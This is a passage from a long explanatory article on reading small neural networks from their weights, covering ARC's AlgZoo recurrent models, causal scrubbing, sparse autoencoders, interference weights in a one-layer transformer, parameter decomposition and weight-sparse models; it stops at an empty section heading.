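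In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* offered a set of models as test cases for this approach. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and ARC trained them on four simple tasks. Some are transformers and others are recurrent networks, which have no attention. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and updates a list of neuron activations, using the same weights at each step. The three models that ARC worked through in detail are all recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

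| Model | Numbers in the input | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two neurons | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Fully understood |
| Four neurons | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less understood |
| Sixteen neurons | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Not understood |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a version of the network with weights of only +1 and −1 that always identifies it. After both steps, the first neuron holds the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, or zero if it doesn't. The second neuron holds the amount by which the first number exceeds the second, or zero if it doesn't. If the numbers are 3 and 1, the neurons end at 0 and 2. The first position then gets a logit of −2 and the second a logit of 2, so the network picks the second position, which holds the smaller number.

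For some inputs, the trained version multiplies the two numbers by slightly different factors before comparing them, so it makes a mistake when the numbers are almost equal. The factors differ by about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048. ARC used the geometry of those inputs to predict an error rate of about one in $2\pi \times 2^{11}$, or one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of inputs.

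ARC's stricter test for full understanding counts surprise in bits. Checking something that had an even chance of being true adds one bit, and finding that two numbers agree to one part in $2^{11}$ adds about eleven. The total also includes any surprise about the model's accuracy that remains after the explanation. The explanation is complete if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that training put into the model. The two-neuron explanation comes to about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing the factors in four regions of the input, and 22 for the near-equality in two others. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimization that training had to do.

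Under this rule, listing every case does not fully explain a larger model, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps and the surprise would soon exceed the information in the weights. For the four-neuron model, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

Neither method worked on the 432-parameter model. ARC worked out what five of its sixteen neurons approximately compute. One computes the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Others compute the largest number with one particular position left out, minus the current number. These are useful because leaving out a position changes the maximum only if that position holds the largest number, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which reaches 99%. But most of the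 other eleven neurons in the trained network connect to one another too densely to describe this way, and the small errors in the descriptions add up.

ARC challenged others to estimate this model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and said that a method for models of this size would be a major breakthrough. Several readers tried to interpret the model. One, Martin Keane, sorted the neurons by their behavior into "comparators", "wave neurons", "bridge neurons" and a few special cases. He found that neuron 7 compares the current number with the largest so far, which agrees with ARC's formula. Another reader described four neurons with a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. These findings describe what the neurons do when the network runs. To meet the challenge, someone would have to derive such facts from the weights and use them to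 predict the model's 95.3% accuracy.

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty here. The recurrent network has 432 parameters but is harder to explain than the largest-of-four transformer, which has 8,320. The recurrent network passes its activations through the same sixteen neurons ten times, so an early result can affect everything that follows, as in a deep network. The transformer has one softmax and no neurons. ARC's failure is therefore weak evidence about one-layer attention-only models, though it suggests that models with several nonlinear steps may be hard to explain. ARC also used a stricter standard than most researchers do, and it isn't known how well the published explanations of one-layer transformers would meet it.

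### Replacing what should not matter

Causal scrubbing takes less work than either of these methods. Shlegeris and seven other researchers introduced it in 2022, the year before his reply to the 2021 paper. An explanation of a model implies that some differences between inputs don't matter to some part of it. To test this, researchers replace that part's activations with those from another input that differs only in those ways, then measure how much of the model's performance remains.

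The largest-of-four model should answer 41 when the input is 12, 41, 40, 7. If the head's output depends only on the largest number, the model should still answer 41 when that output is replaced with the head's output for 41, 3, 5, 19. Someone who thought the output depended on the first number would instead take the replacement from an input that starts with 12, such as 12, 60, 3, 9, and the model would then answer 60. Over many inputs, the model would keep nearly all of its accuracy with replacements based on the true explanation and lose most of it with replacements based on the false one.

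A good score shows that the differences an explanation ignores don't matter on average for the tested inputs. That is useful evidence, and Filan noted that some explanations held up worse under this method than researchers had expected. But the test requires running the model, so it can't show that anyone has read the behavior from the weights. It can also miss a rare input, such as the word "yield" in an article about the budget, where the supposedly irrelevant part determines the output.

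Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a harsher test of the same kind as causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing gives the unexplained parts of the model ordinary values, whereas a proof gives them the worst values they could have. In the example with random matrices, the errors under scrubbing would be around 181, but a proof that avoided multiplying the matrices would have to allow for errors of up to 32,768.

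Gross mainly objects that causal scrubbing doesn't reward simplicity. The whole network gets a perfect score as an explanation of itself. Counting the components in an explanation doesn't solve this, because one could call the entire network a single component. Measuring how many bits it takes to describe the behavior creates the opposite problem. If a model always finds the largest number, "it computes the maximum" is a very short and perfectly accurate description, but it leaves out how the model does it. A proof avoids both problems because its length includes the steps that connect the explanation to the weights.

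Gross still thinks well of causal scrubbing. He expects a probabilistic version of compact proofs to look much like it, with an added penalty for the computation needed to state and check the explanation.

### Understanding without a proof

One can object that this is the wrong standard for understanding. Someone who knows that the head attends to larger numbers and copies them seems to understand the largest-of-four model. Yet they can prove a guarantee of 67.5% if they may multiply out the QK matrices and 31.6% if they may not, even though their understanding of the model is the same in both cases.

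Other sciences don't usually demand this kind of proof. Gross gave the example of explaining how a person grows. A biologist would describe the processes of growth, but a proof would also have to show that no molecule in the body acts like a lethal poison, even one that kills in tiny doses. Filan added that neuroscientists who identify the function of a brain area don't then prove that nothing else can influence it.

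Gross replies that there are two things to explain. The first is how a network could do the task at all, which he thinks interpretability research has explained well. The second is why this particular network does it that way, including why the rest of the network doesn't interfere. Someone who can't explain the second may have the right algorithm in mind without knowing that the model will follow it on the next input. He also found that whenever he got stuck on a proof about modular addition, there was something he had only thought he understood.

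The reply is persuasive when the missing part has a discoverable explanation, such as how the OV matrices copy 64 numbers or why the errors in the integral cancel. It is less persuasive when the missing part is structureless noise. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't accumulate. If so, a person could know everything worth knowing about a model and still be unable to prove much about it without a lot of computation. A good guarantee that takes little computation to prove is therefore strong evidence that an explanation is right, but failing to get one doesn't show that the explanation is wrong.

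A good score doesn't guarantee that a person understands the model, either. The length of a proof doesn't reflect how long it took to find, so a computer could search for months and produce a short proof that nobody can follow. ARC hopes to produce its estimates with a general algorithm and regards its work on individual neurons as a warm-up. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability.

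## What does one find in the weights of a one-layer language model?

Gross and colleagues could look through a whole QK table, but a language model's tables have thousands of rows. If the model has an MLP layer, one also has to find out what its neurons represent.

### From neurons to features

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, which they described as "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". Most of its neurons were hard to interpret. One responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

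They therefore replaced the neurons with a larger set of units called features. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained for this purpose, approximates the list of neuron activations $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the fixed pattern of neuron activity that belongs to feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is. Training penalizes both errors in the approximation and active features, so only a few features are active at a time. Bricken and colleagues looked most closely at a set of 4,096.

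Many of these features have a clear meaning. One responds mainly to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron that behaves most like this feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, scored a sample of features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis.

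To measure how much of the model the features accounted for, Bricken and colleagues replaced the neuron activations with the autoencoder's approximation of them. The model kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP layer provides. With a set of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* objects to scores of this kind because they depend on how bad the model becomes when the replaced part is removed. A reply to the post gives an example where the original loss is 2, the loss with features is 3, and the loss of the broken model is 13. The features then recover about 90% of the loss, even though the model has become much worse. The 79% is less inflated than that, since Bricken and colleagues compared against a model that had lost only its MLP layer. But they also warned that each further percentage point probably takes more features than the last, so the missing 21% could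 involve most of what the layer does.

### Weights that serve no purpose

Bricken and colleagues trained a second model on the same data from a different random starting point and found an Arabic feature in it too. The two features were active on nearly the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the logits had a correlation of only 0.23. Both features strongly promoted Arabic script, but their smaller effects on thousands of other tokens had little in common.

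An even clearer case was a feature for "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, which predicts the full stop that follows. Its activations in the two models had a correlation of 0.98, but its effects on the logits were negatively correlated. The full stop was the only token with a large weight in both.

Bricken and colleagues suspected that the unrelated weights were interference. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one component on another, found by multiplying the matrices between them. Every entry in the 2021 tables is a virtual weight. An interference weight is a virtual weight between interpretable components that is useless to the model or makes its predictions worse.

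Such weights appear when a model has more connections to store than dimensions to store them in. Suppose a model has to pass three features through a residual stream with only two dimensions. One solution is to give them directions 120° apart. The weights from each feature at the input to each feature at the output are then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

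since the cosine of 120° is −0.5. The model only needs the ones. If a single feature is active, a ReLU at the output turns the negative numbers into zeros and the result is perfect. If two features are active, both come out at 0.5 instead of 1. These errors cost little if the features rarely appear together, and in exchange the model gets to keep a third feature.

Olah and colleagues (2025) trained toy networks of this form with 100 features and 20 dimensions. In two networks trained from different random starting points, the useful weights were clearly positive, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other, much as in the language models. They then trained networks to imitate a more complicated circuit, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. In these networks, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights isn't enough to remove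 interference. Olah and colleagues asked readers to treat these results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

Turner, Wu and Batson considered two main definitions of interference. The first compares each weight with its value in an ideal model that didn't need to compress anything. The second is based on whether the loss goes up when the weight is removed. Nobody knows the ideal weights of a language model, so they used the second definition when they looked for interference in a trained transformer.

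### Expanding the model

They trained their small model, which has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. Its loss on new text, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly. The loss was still falling when training stopped, so a model trained longer might contain a different amount of interference.

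Turner, Wu and Batson replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder that has 4,096 features. A transcoder predicts the MLP layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder reproduces the neuron activations. With a transcoder, one can therefore multiply matrices from a token to a feature, and from a feature to a logit. The researchers added the transcoder's prediction error to the logits as a separate correction, so that the expanded model gives exactly the same predictions as the original. This correction isn't part of any virtual weight, and they left it out of their measurements.

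The expanded model has six families of virtual weights. The inputs labelled "token" below also include the 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 inputs in total:

| Family | What each weight measures | Size | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens to logits | Direct effect of the current token on a possible next token | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21 million |
| QK | Attention score for a pair of tokens | 4 heads × 5,120 × 5,120 | 105 million |
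| Tokens to logits through OV | Effect of an attended token on a possible next token | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 84 million |
| Tokens to features | Direct effect of the current token on a feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21 million |
| Tokens to features through OV | Effect of an attended token on a feature | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 84 million |
| Features to logits | Effect of a feature on a possible next token | 4,096 × 4,096 | 17 million |

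This comes to about 331 million weights, of which 210 million are in the first three families. These families are the tables of the 2021 paper with positions added. They don't depend on the transcoder, so badly chosen features can't cause interference in them.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson give each virtual weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. Write $a$ for the list of amounts that the weight adds to each logit, and $p$ for the model's probabilities. The effectiveness is

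$$\tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\bigr],$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_p(a)$ is the variance of those amounts when each token counts in proportion to its probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training text. The formula estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, between the predictions with and without the weight. If a weight added the same amount to every logit, the variance would be zero, which is right because such a change has no effect after the softmax.

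Many weights affect only one logit. For a weight $w$ that leads to token $j$, the formula becomes

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\bigr],$$

where $s$ is how active the weight's source is. For a weight from the current token, $s$ is 1 when that token is present and 0 otherwise. For a weight through a head, $s$ is the attention that the token receives.

A large weight can score low on this measure. Suppose one weight adds 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 20%. When its source is present, the formula gives ½ × 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.02 nats. Another weight, four times as large, adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.01%. For this weight the formula gives 0.0002 nats, a hundredth as much.

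Helpfulness is the average amount by which the loss rises when one removes the weight. It is negative if the weight makes the predictions worse. For a weight that leads to a single logit, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\bigl(1 - p_j(1-e^{-sw})\bigr) + sw\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if $j$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise.

A weight might add 0.5 to the logit of a token that has a probability of 20% with the weight in place. Removing the weight would lower the loss by 0.08 if the token is wrong and raise it by 0.42 if the token is right. The weight therefore reduces the loss on average if the token is right more than about 16% of the time.

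Most weights help on some tokens and harm on others, so it takes a lot of text to tell which effect is larger. Turner, Wu and Batson calculated effectiveness for all 331 million weights, using 537 million tokens. Measuring helpfulness takes much more compute for the families that don't lead directly to logits, so in those families they measured it only for their worked examples and for random samples.

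### From "IN" to "utions"

In the ACETYLCHOLINE example, where "E" should follow "IN", the largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions", the end of words like "solutions". (The direct contribution is nevertheless largest for "Mrs", because it also includes the effect of the position.)

"utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. The second term in the formula for helpfulness is therefore always zero and the first is always negative, so the weight can only do harm. It has little effect, because other parts of the model make "utions" very unlikely in the places where "IN" occurs. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

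Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness gives a much more sensible list. "T" comes first and "E" second, and the other leading tokens are capital letters that could plausibly continue a word. Ranking by helpfulness gives largely the same result for these top few weights.

As far as Turner, Wu and Batson know, this is the first interference weight anyone has demonstrated in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss. Anthropic's researchers had already noticed many virtual weights between features that were never active together in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They suspected interference but had no further evidence for it.

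The size of a weight from "IN" is a poor guide to its importance. The median weight is about a third as large as the largest one, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the highest. The effectiveness scores also have no gap separating the weights that matter from those that don't.

### When the largest weights can be trusted

A feature can sometimes be understood from its largest weights. One transcoder feature is active on Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its most negative weights lead to pieces of European text, such as "European" and "fran". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

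Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages. Its largest weights are to tokens in Arabic script, which don't help predict French. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but some interference remains at the top, in the form of harmful weights.

The most misleading example is a feature that is strongly active only on newlines, mostly in blocks of repeated declarations in languages such as Java. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. The weight from the newline token, which one would expect to be large and positive, is small and easy to miss.

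The position weights are nearly irrelevant. Each position affects the feature both directly and through attention, and these two effects almost cancel. The remaining effect is roughly constant and is at most about 30% of what is required to activate the feature.

The feature depends on attention to earlier tokens such as "public" and ");", which indicate this kind of code. Newlines and other whitespace tokens attend to them about equally, so attention doesn't distinguish between the two. The direct weights do, because they are strongly negative for whitespace tokens other than the newline. Here is the mechanism with invented numbers, where the feature is active if the total is above 3:

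| Current token and context | Through attention | Direct | Total | Active? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newline among declarations | 5 | 0.2 | 5.2 | Yes |
| Spaces among declarations | 5 | −4 | 1 | No |
| Newline in ordinary prose | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | No |

The feature responds to newlines because the newline token is one of the few whitespace tokens that don't suppress it. Turner, Wu and Batson found this explanation because the negative whitespace weights and the newline weight rank at the top by both effectiveness and helpfulness. They still had to run the model on 271 texts to learn that the position effects cancel and what attention contributes.

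### How many weights the model needs

To see whether these examples were typical, Turner, Wu and Batson measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, as expected. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and within each family the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times as high as any harmful one. Training apparently leaves many harmful weights, but only among the less effective ones.

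One could then hope to delete the interference and read what is left. Turner, Wu and Batson removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

An increase of 0.01 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about 1% on average, which is hard to notice, and an increase of 0.07 nats lowers it by about 7%. Removing the smallest weights first, instead of those with the least effect, does far more damage at every stage. When only 1% of the weights remain, slightly more than the number of parameters in the original model, the predictions become significantly worse.

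A better way of choosing which weights to remove would probably not change this result much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect at all. If the same proportion holds for the whole model, about 158 million weights are helpful. Some of these may be helpful only by chance in the text used for the measurement, but tens of percent remain after excluding every weight whose effect isn't statistically clear.

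Keeping every helpful weight is a very strict requirement, since many of them help by a negligible amount. Turner, Wu and Batson also added up the helpfulness of all the helpful weights in the sample. The top 2.43% of weights account for 90% of the total, and the top 13.6% account for 99%. For the whole model, these percentages would be about 8 million and 45 million weights.

The lower figure is encouraging, because 8 million readable weights might be easier to understand than 2.9 million unreadable ones. But nobody has built that smaller model, since finding the right 8 million weights would require measuring how much each of the 331 million helps. The estimate also assumes that the effect of removing many weights is the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Suppose two weights always act together, one adding 4 to a logit and the other subtracting 4. Removing either one alone could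 do a lot of damage, so one of them may look very helpful, but removing both changes nothing.

### Why so many remain

Turner, Wu and Batson think the main problem is their choice of units, which they call the basis. The same computation can need many weights in one basis and few in another. Suppose 1,000 tokens end words and 2,000 begin them. In a table of individual tokens, the rule that a new word begins after another ends takes two million entries, and all of them could be helpful. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", the rule takes a single connection, plus a list of the 3,000 tokens in the two groups.

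Filtering cannot produce this shorter description, because it only deletes entries and someone has to find the groups first. Other researchers start with different units, either by splitting up the parameters or by training models in which most weights are zero.

The measurements support the claim that filtering isn't enough, but they don't show that a much better basis exists. Some of the helpful weights may record facts that no grouping would shorten. For example, "T" follows "IN" more often than "E" does, and a reader couldn't infer that from knowing which tokens are capital letters. Lillicrap and Kording's comparison with Go suggests that a model of ordinary text would contain many such facts.

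The existing units are also imperfect, since several transcoder features still respond to unrelated things and each of the four heads probably has several roles. A better transcoder could therefore reduce the number of weights in the families that involve features, but it would not change the 21 million direct weights from tokens to logits, where "utions" appears.

Competition for attention is a separate difficulty. The effectiveness score for a QK weight accounts for how removing that weight changes the attention other tokens receive, but it doesn't describe what happens when several patterns compete in the same text. Even a short list of helpful QK weights would therefore leave the problem that Shlegeris raised unsolved.

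### What this means for reading the tables

Elhage and colleagues read their tables mainly by listing the largest entries. This often works, as the Chinese feature shows, but the largest entry can also be one that only makes the predictions worse. The entry for "IN" and "utions" describes the model accurately, and a reader can calculate it from the weights alone, but the weights don't show that it is useless, because that depends on which tokens follow "IN" in real text.

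This result supports Shlegeris's view that one needs the data, even for the bigram table, where he hadn't seen a problem. That table involves no competition for attention, so a person can say exactly what the entry for "IN" and "utions" does and still be wrong to think that the model has learned the bigram.

Olah's concern about unusual inputs applies here too. Effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over the training text, so a model without its interference weights may behave differently from the original on other kinds of text. If a text already made "utions" a likely continuation of "IN", the weight would make it more likely still. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are among the causes of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They thought one could probably ignore interference when studying whether a model is aligned,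 but said this needs serious scrutiny.

Some interpretability researchers have proposed a harder test of whether one can read a language model, which is to rewrite it as ordinary code and lookup tables. One candidate is a one-layer model with an MLP and 21 million parameters, trained on simple stories. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write these stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. The model's sentences are mostly grammatical, but its plots are not coherent. In one story, a girl out for a walk is suddenly flying through the sky.

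The proposed method closely resembles the expansion that Turner, Wu and Batson carried out, with transcoder features replacing neurons and tables connecting the features. The person rewriting the model would then ask whether the code and tables seem simpler than the weights. One sceptic expected tens to hundreds of megabytes of tangled code. The 2026 model is about seven times smaller than the storytelling one, and the 45 million weights that account for 99% of its helpfulness would alone fill 90 megabytes at two bytes each.

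## Could other methods make the weights readable?

Turner, Wu and Batson suspected that their expanded model needed so many weights because they had written it in terms of tokens and transcoder features. One alternative is to look for better units in the weights themselves. Researchers have also trained models to have simpler weights and used language models to interpret weights.

### Splitting weights into simpler parts

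The choice of units can make a matrix much simpler. Here is a small one written as a sum of two parts:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the only inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The matrix on the left uses all four of its entries on both. But the first part on the right turns (1, 1) into (4, 4) and (1, −1) into zero, while the second turns (1, 1) into zero and (1, −1) into (2, −2), so each input needs only one part. If we use these two inputs as the coordinate axes, the matrix has just two nonzero entries, 4 and 2.

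If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, splitting the matrix into its two columns would be better, because each input would then use one column. We can't tell from the four numbers in the matrix which inputs it will receive, so the best way to split it depends on the data.

Parameter decomposition applies this idea to whole networks. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. It tries to split a network's weights into a sum of components that are as simple as possible, most of which are not needed for any one input. Each component is as large as the network itself, so splitting the 2.9 million weights of the 2026 one-layer model into 1,000 components would take 2.9 billion numbers. Researchers must also set in advance how many components an input uses, which nobody knows for a real model.

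*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) avoids both problems by splitting each weight matrix into pieces of the form $u v^{\top}$, like the two parts in the example. Each piece takes the dot product of its input with $v$ and outputs $u$ scaled by the result. For a 256 by 1,024 matrix, describing a piece takes 1,280 numbers instead of 262,144.

A small extra network predicts how important each piece is on a given input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and penalizes any change in the original network's output. The lower a piece's importance, the more the method may shrink it. The method also penalizes importance itself, to keep the number of pieces marked as necessary small. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including some that the earlier method had struggled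 with. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended it to small transformers.

The largest test so far in this line of work is on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained the pieces to minimize a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalizes |
| --- | --- |
| Random removal | Changes in the predictions when unimportant pieces shrink by random amounts |
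| Adversarial removal | The same changes when an optimizer looks for the most damaging amounts |
| Importance | Needing many pieces on one token |
| Frequency | Pieces that are needed on many tokens, since they may combine unrelated jobs |
| Remainder | Any difference between a weight matrix and the sum of its pieces |

Adversarial removal is meant to catch pieces that only look unnecessary, such as two whose effects cancel, so that removing both at once changes nothing. It also rules out a decomposition that has a separate component for every training text, which could reproduce all the outputs without revealing anything about how the model works.

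The decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 matter at any one token. Allowing up to eight times as many pieces hardly changed how many the method used, whereas with transcoders the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the number available. This favors the pieces, because it suggests that their number depends on the model and not on a researcher's choice.

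They also make attention easier to describe. The model's second layer uses 15 pieces of the query matrix and 48 of the key matrix. These form 720 pairs, far fewer than the entries in a token-by-token table, and each attention score is approximately the sum of their contributions. In one pair, the query piece responds to verbs like "is" and the key piece responds to "it". Another pair makes several heads attend to recent tokens, which someone studying one head at a time could easily miss.

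The scores still go through a softmax, so tokens compete for attention as before. Even Bushnaq and colleagues' weight-based measure of how strongly two pieces interact needs some data, because the weights don't show whether a piece usually has a positive or a negative activation when it matters. The researchers had to run the model to find out.

### Six pieces or 150?

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pieces that would still predict "her". They did this once without adversarial removal and once with it:

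| Pieces in the explanation | Probability of "her" using these pieces | Probability with other pieces present in a damaging combination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.895 | Less than 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six pieces give a simple but incomplete explanation of why the model predicts "her". Some carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and others detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The explanation leaves out the pieces that make other answers less likely. The six pieces also give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does, which is suspicious.

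Showing that the model needs these pieces wouldn't solve this problem. Removing just one of them from the full model does change its top answer to "his", but a circuit can contain parts the model needs, and be enough to produce an answer, while still omitting most of what the model does.

The full decomposition isn't very robust either. With random removal, its loss is 2.84 nats, which the original model reached about 27% of the way through training, before finishing at 2.71. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. Nobody knows how much robustness is enough, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every possible attack, because an adversary can add up many tiny interference effects that would never line up in practice. Gross and colleagues had a similar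 problem with proofs that assume the worst about noise.

The diagrams of how pieces influence each other are also incomplete explanations. They show how strongly one piece affected another on a particular text, but a reader can't calculate the model's output from them.

The researchers were able to edit the model by hand. They found a piece that is active at the start of emoticons such as ":)" and changed what it writes, so that the model predicts a surprised face instead. However, conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better result with fewer side effects. The researchers chose this task because the model had a few pieces that seemed to deal only with emoticons.

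### Training most weights to be zero

Another approach is to make the weights simple during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

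They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron is positive on both kinds of opening mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. If that value is positive, the model closes with a double mark. Otherwise, it closes with a single one. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections altogether, so tracing all of them would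 not take long.

A second circuit led to a successful prediction. To decide whether to close one list or two nested ones, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the earlier tokens. Two brackets would give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the full model to make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This resembles predicting "keep it in bay" from a head's tables, and it's good evidence that the circuit describes something the full model does.

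The main drawback is that making more of a model's parameters zero worsens its predictions if the total number of parameters stays the same. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights are more capable and have smaller circuits, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and doubt that such models will ever match the best ordinary ones. Explaining the circuits still took a lot of work. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, even though they had chosen ones that looked simple.

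Small circuits in sparse models may also be unfaithful, meaning they produce the right answers in a different way from the full model. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the problem with their six pieces to affect most methods that look for circuits by switching parts off, unless those methods include an adversarial test. Their evidence comes from an ordinary model, so it doesn't show how serious the problem is in a sparse one. The nested-list prediction is reassuring because Gao and colleagues tested it on the full model, but it covers only one circuit.

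### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can also use sparse models to test something close to Shlegeris's criterion, that a person can tell what each parameter is for. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain individual MLP weights without first choosing a task. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function describing those places.

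To test the function, they removed the weight everywhere, then restored it only where the function applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the function applies leaves an increase of 0.002, the function accounts for 80% of the effect. Restoring it only in the other places should then lower the loss only slightly. A function passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, the other places accounted for at most 25%, and it applied to no more than half of all tokens.

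On new text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights they sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models reliably passed. In a sparse model that Drori trained on simple stories, 9.6% did. The figure was 1.5% for an ordinary model with the same design as Drori's, and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, a small standard language model.

Sparse training clearly helps, but at least about 85% of the nonzero weights still had no reliable short description. The test is also easier than Shlegeris's criterion because it uses data and covers only when a weight matters. A function could correctly identify every place where a weight has an effect without showing what that effect is or why it helps.

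### Layers that multiply

One can also replace the part of the MLP layer that makes it hard to read. Instead of applying a function like ReLU, a bilinear layer calculates two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them:

$$m(x) = W_{\text{out}}\bigl[(W_1 x) \odot (W_2 x)\bigr],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The result is still nonlinear, but each output is just a sum of products of two input entries:

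$$m_k(x) = \sum_{i,j} B_{kij}\, x_i x_j, \qquad B_{kij} = \sum_n (W_{\text{out}})_{kn}(W_1)_{ni}(W_2)_{nj}.$$

The numbers $B_{kij}$ depend only on the weights, so they are the same for every input and finding them doesn't require running the model.

In the earlier example of a ReLU neuron, there was no good way to divide the effect on "mind" between "keep" and "in". A bilinear neuron could multiply a signal for "keep" by a signal for "in". The product is 1 if both signals are 1, and 0 if either is missing. The table has a single entry for this pair, so there's no need to divide the effect.

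Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite work by Pearce and colleagues (2024) on bilinear layers as a continuation of the 2021 approach, because it also looks for circuits by examining weight matrices. But bilinear layers help only with models that have them, and they don't remove the softmax from attention. The tables can also be very large. A layer of width 256 has about 8.4 million values of $B$, counting each pair of input entries once. These values refer to coordinates of the residual stream, so a reader would still have to translate them into tokens or features.

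### Giving the weights to a language model

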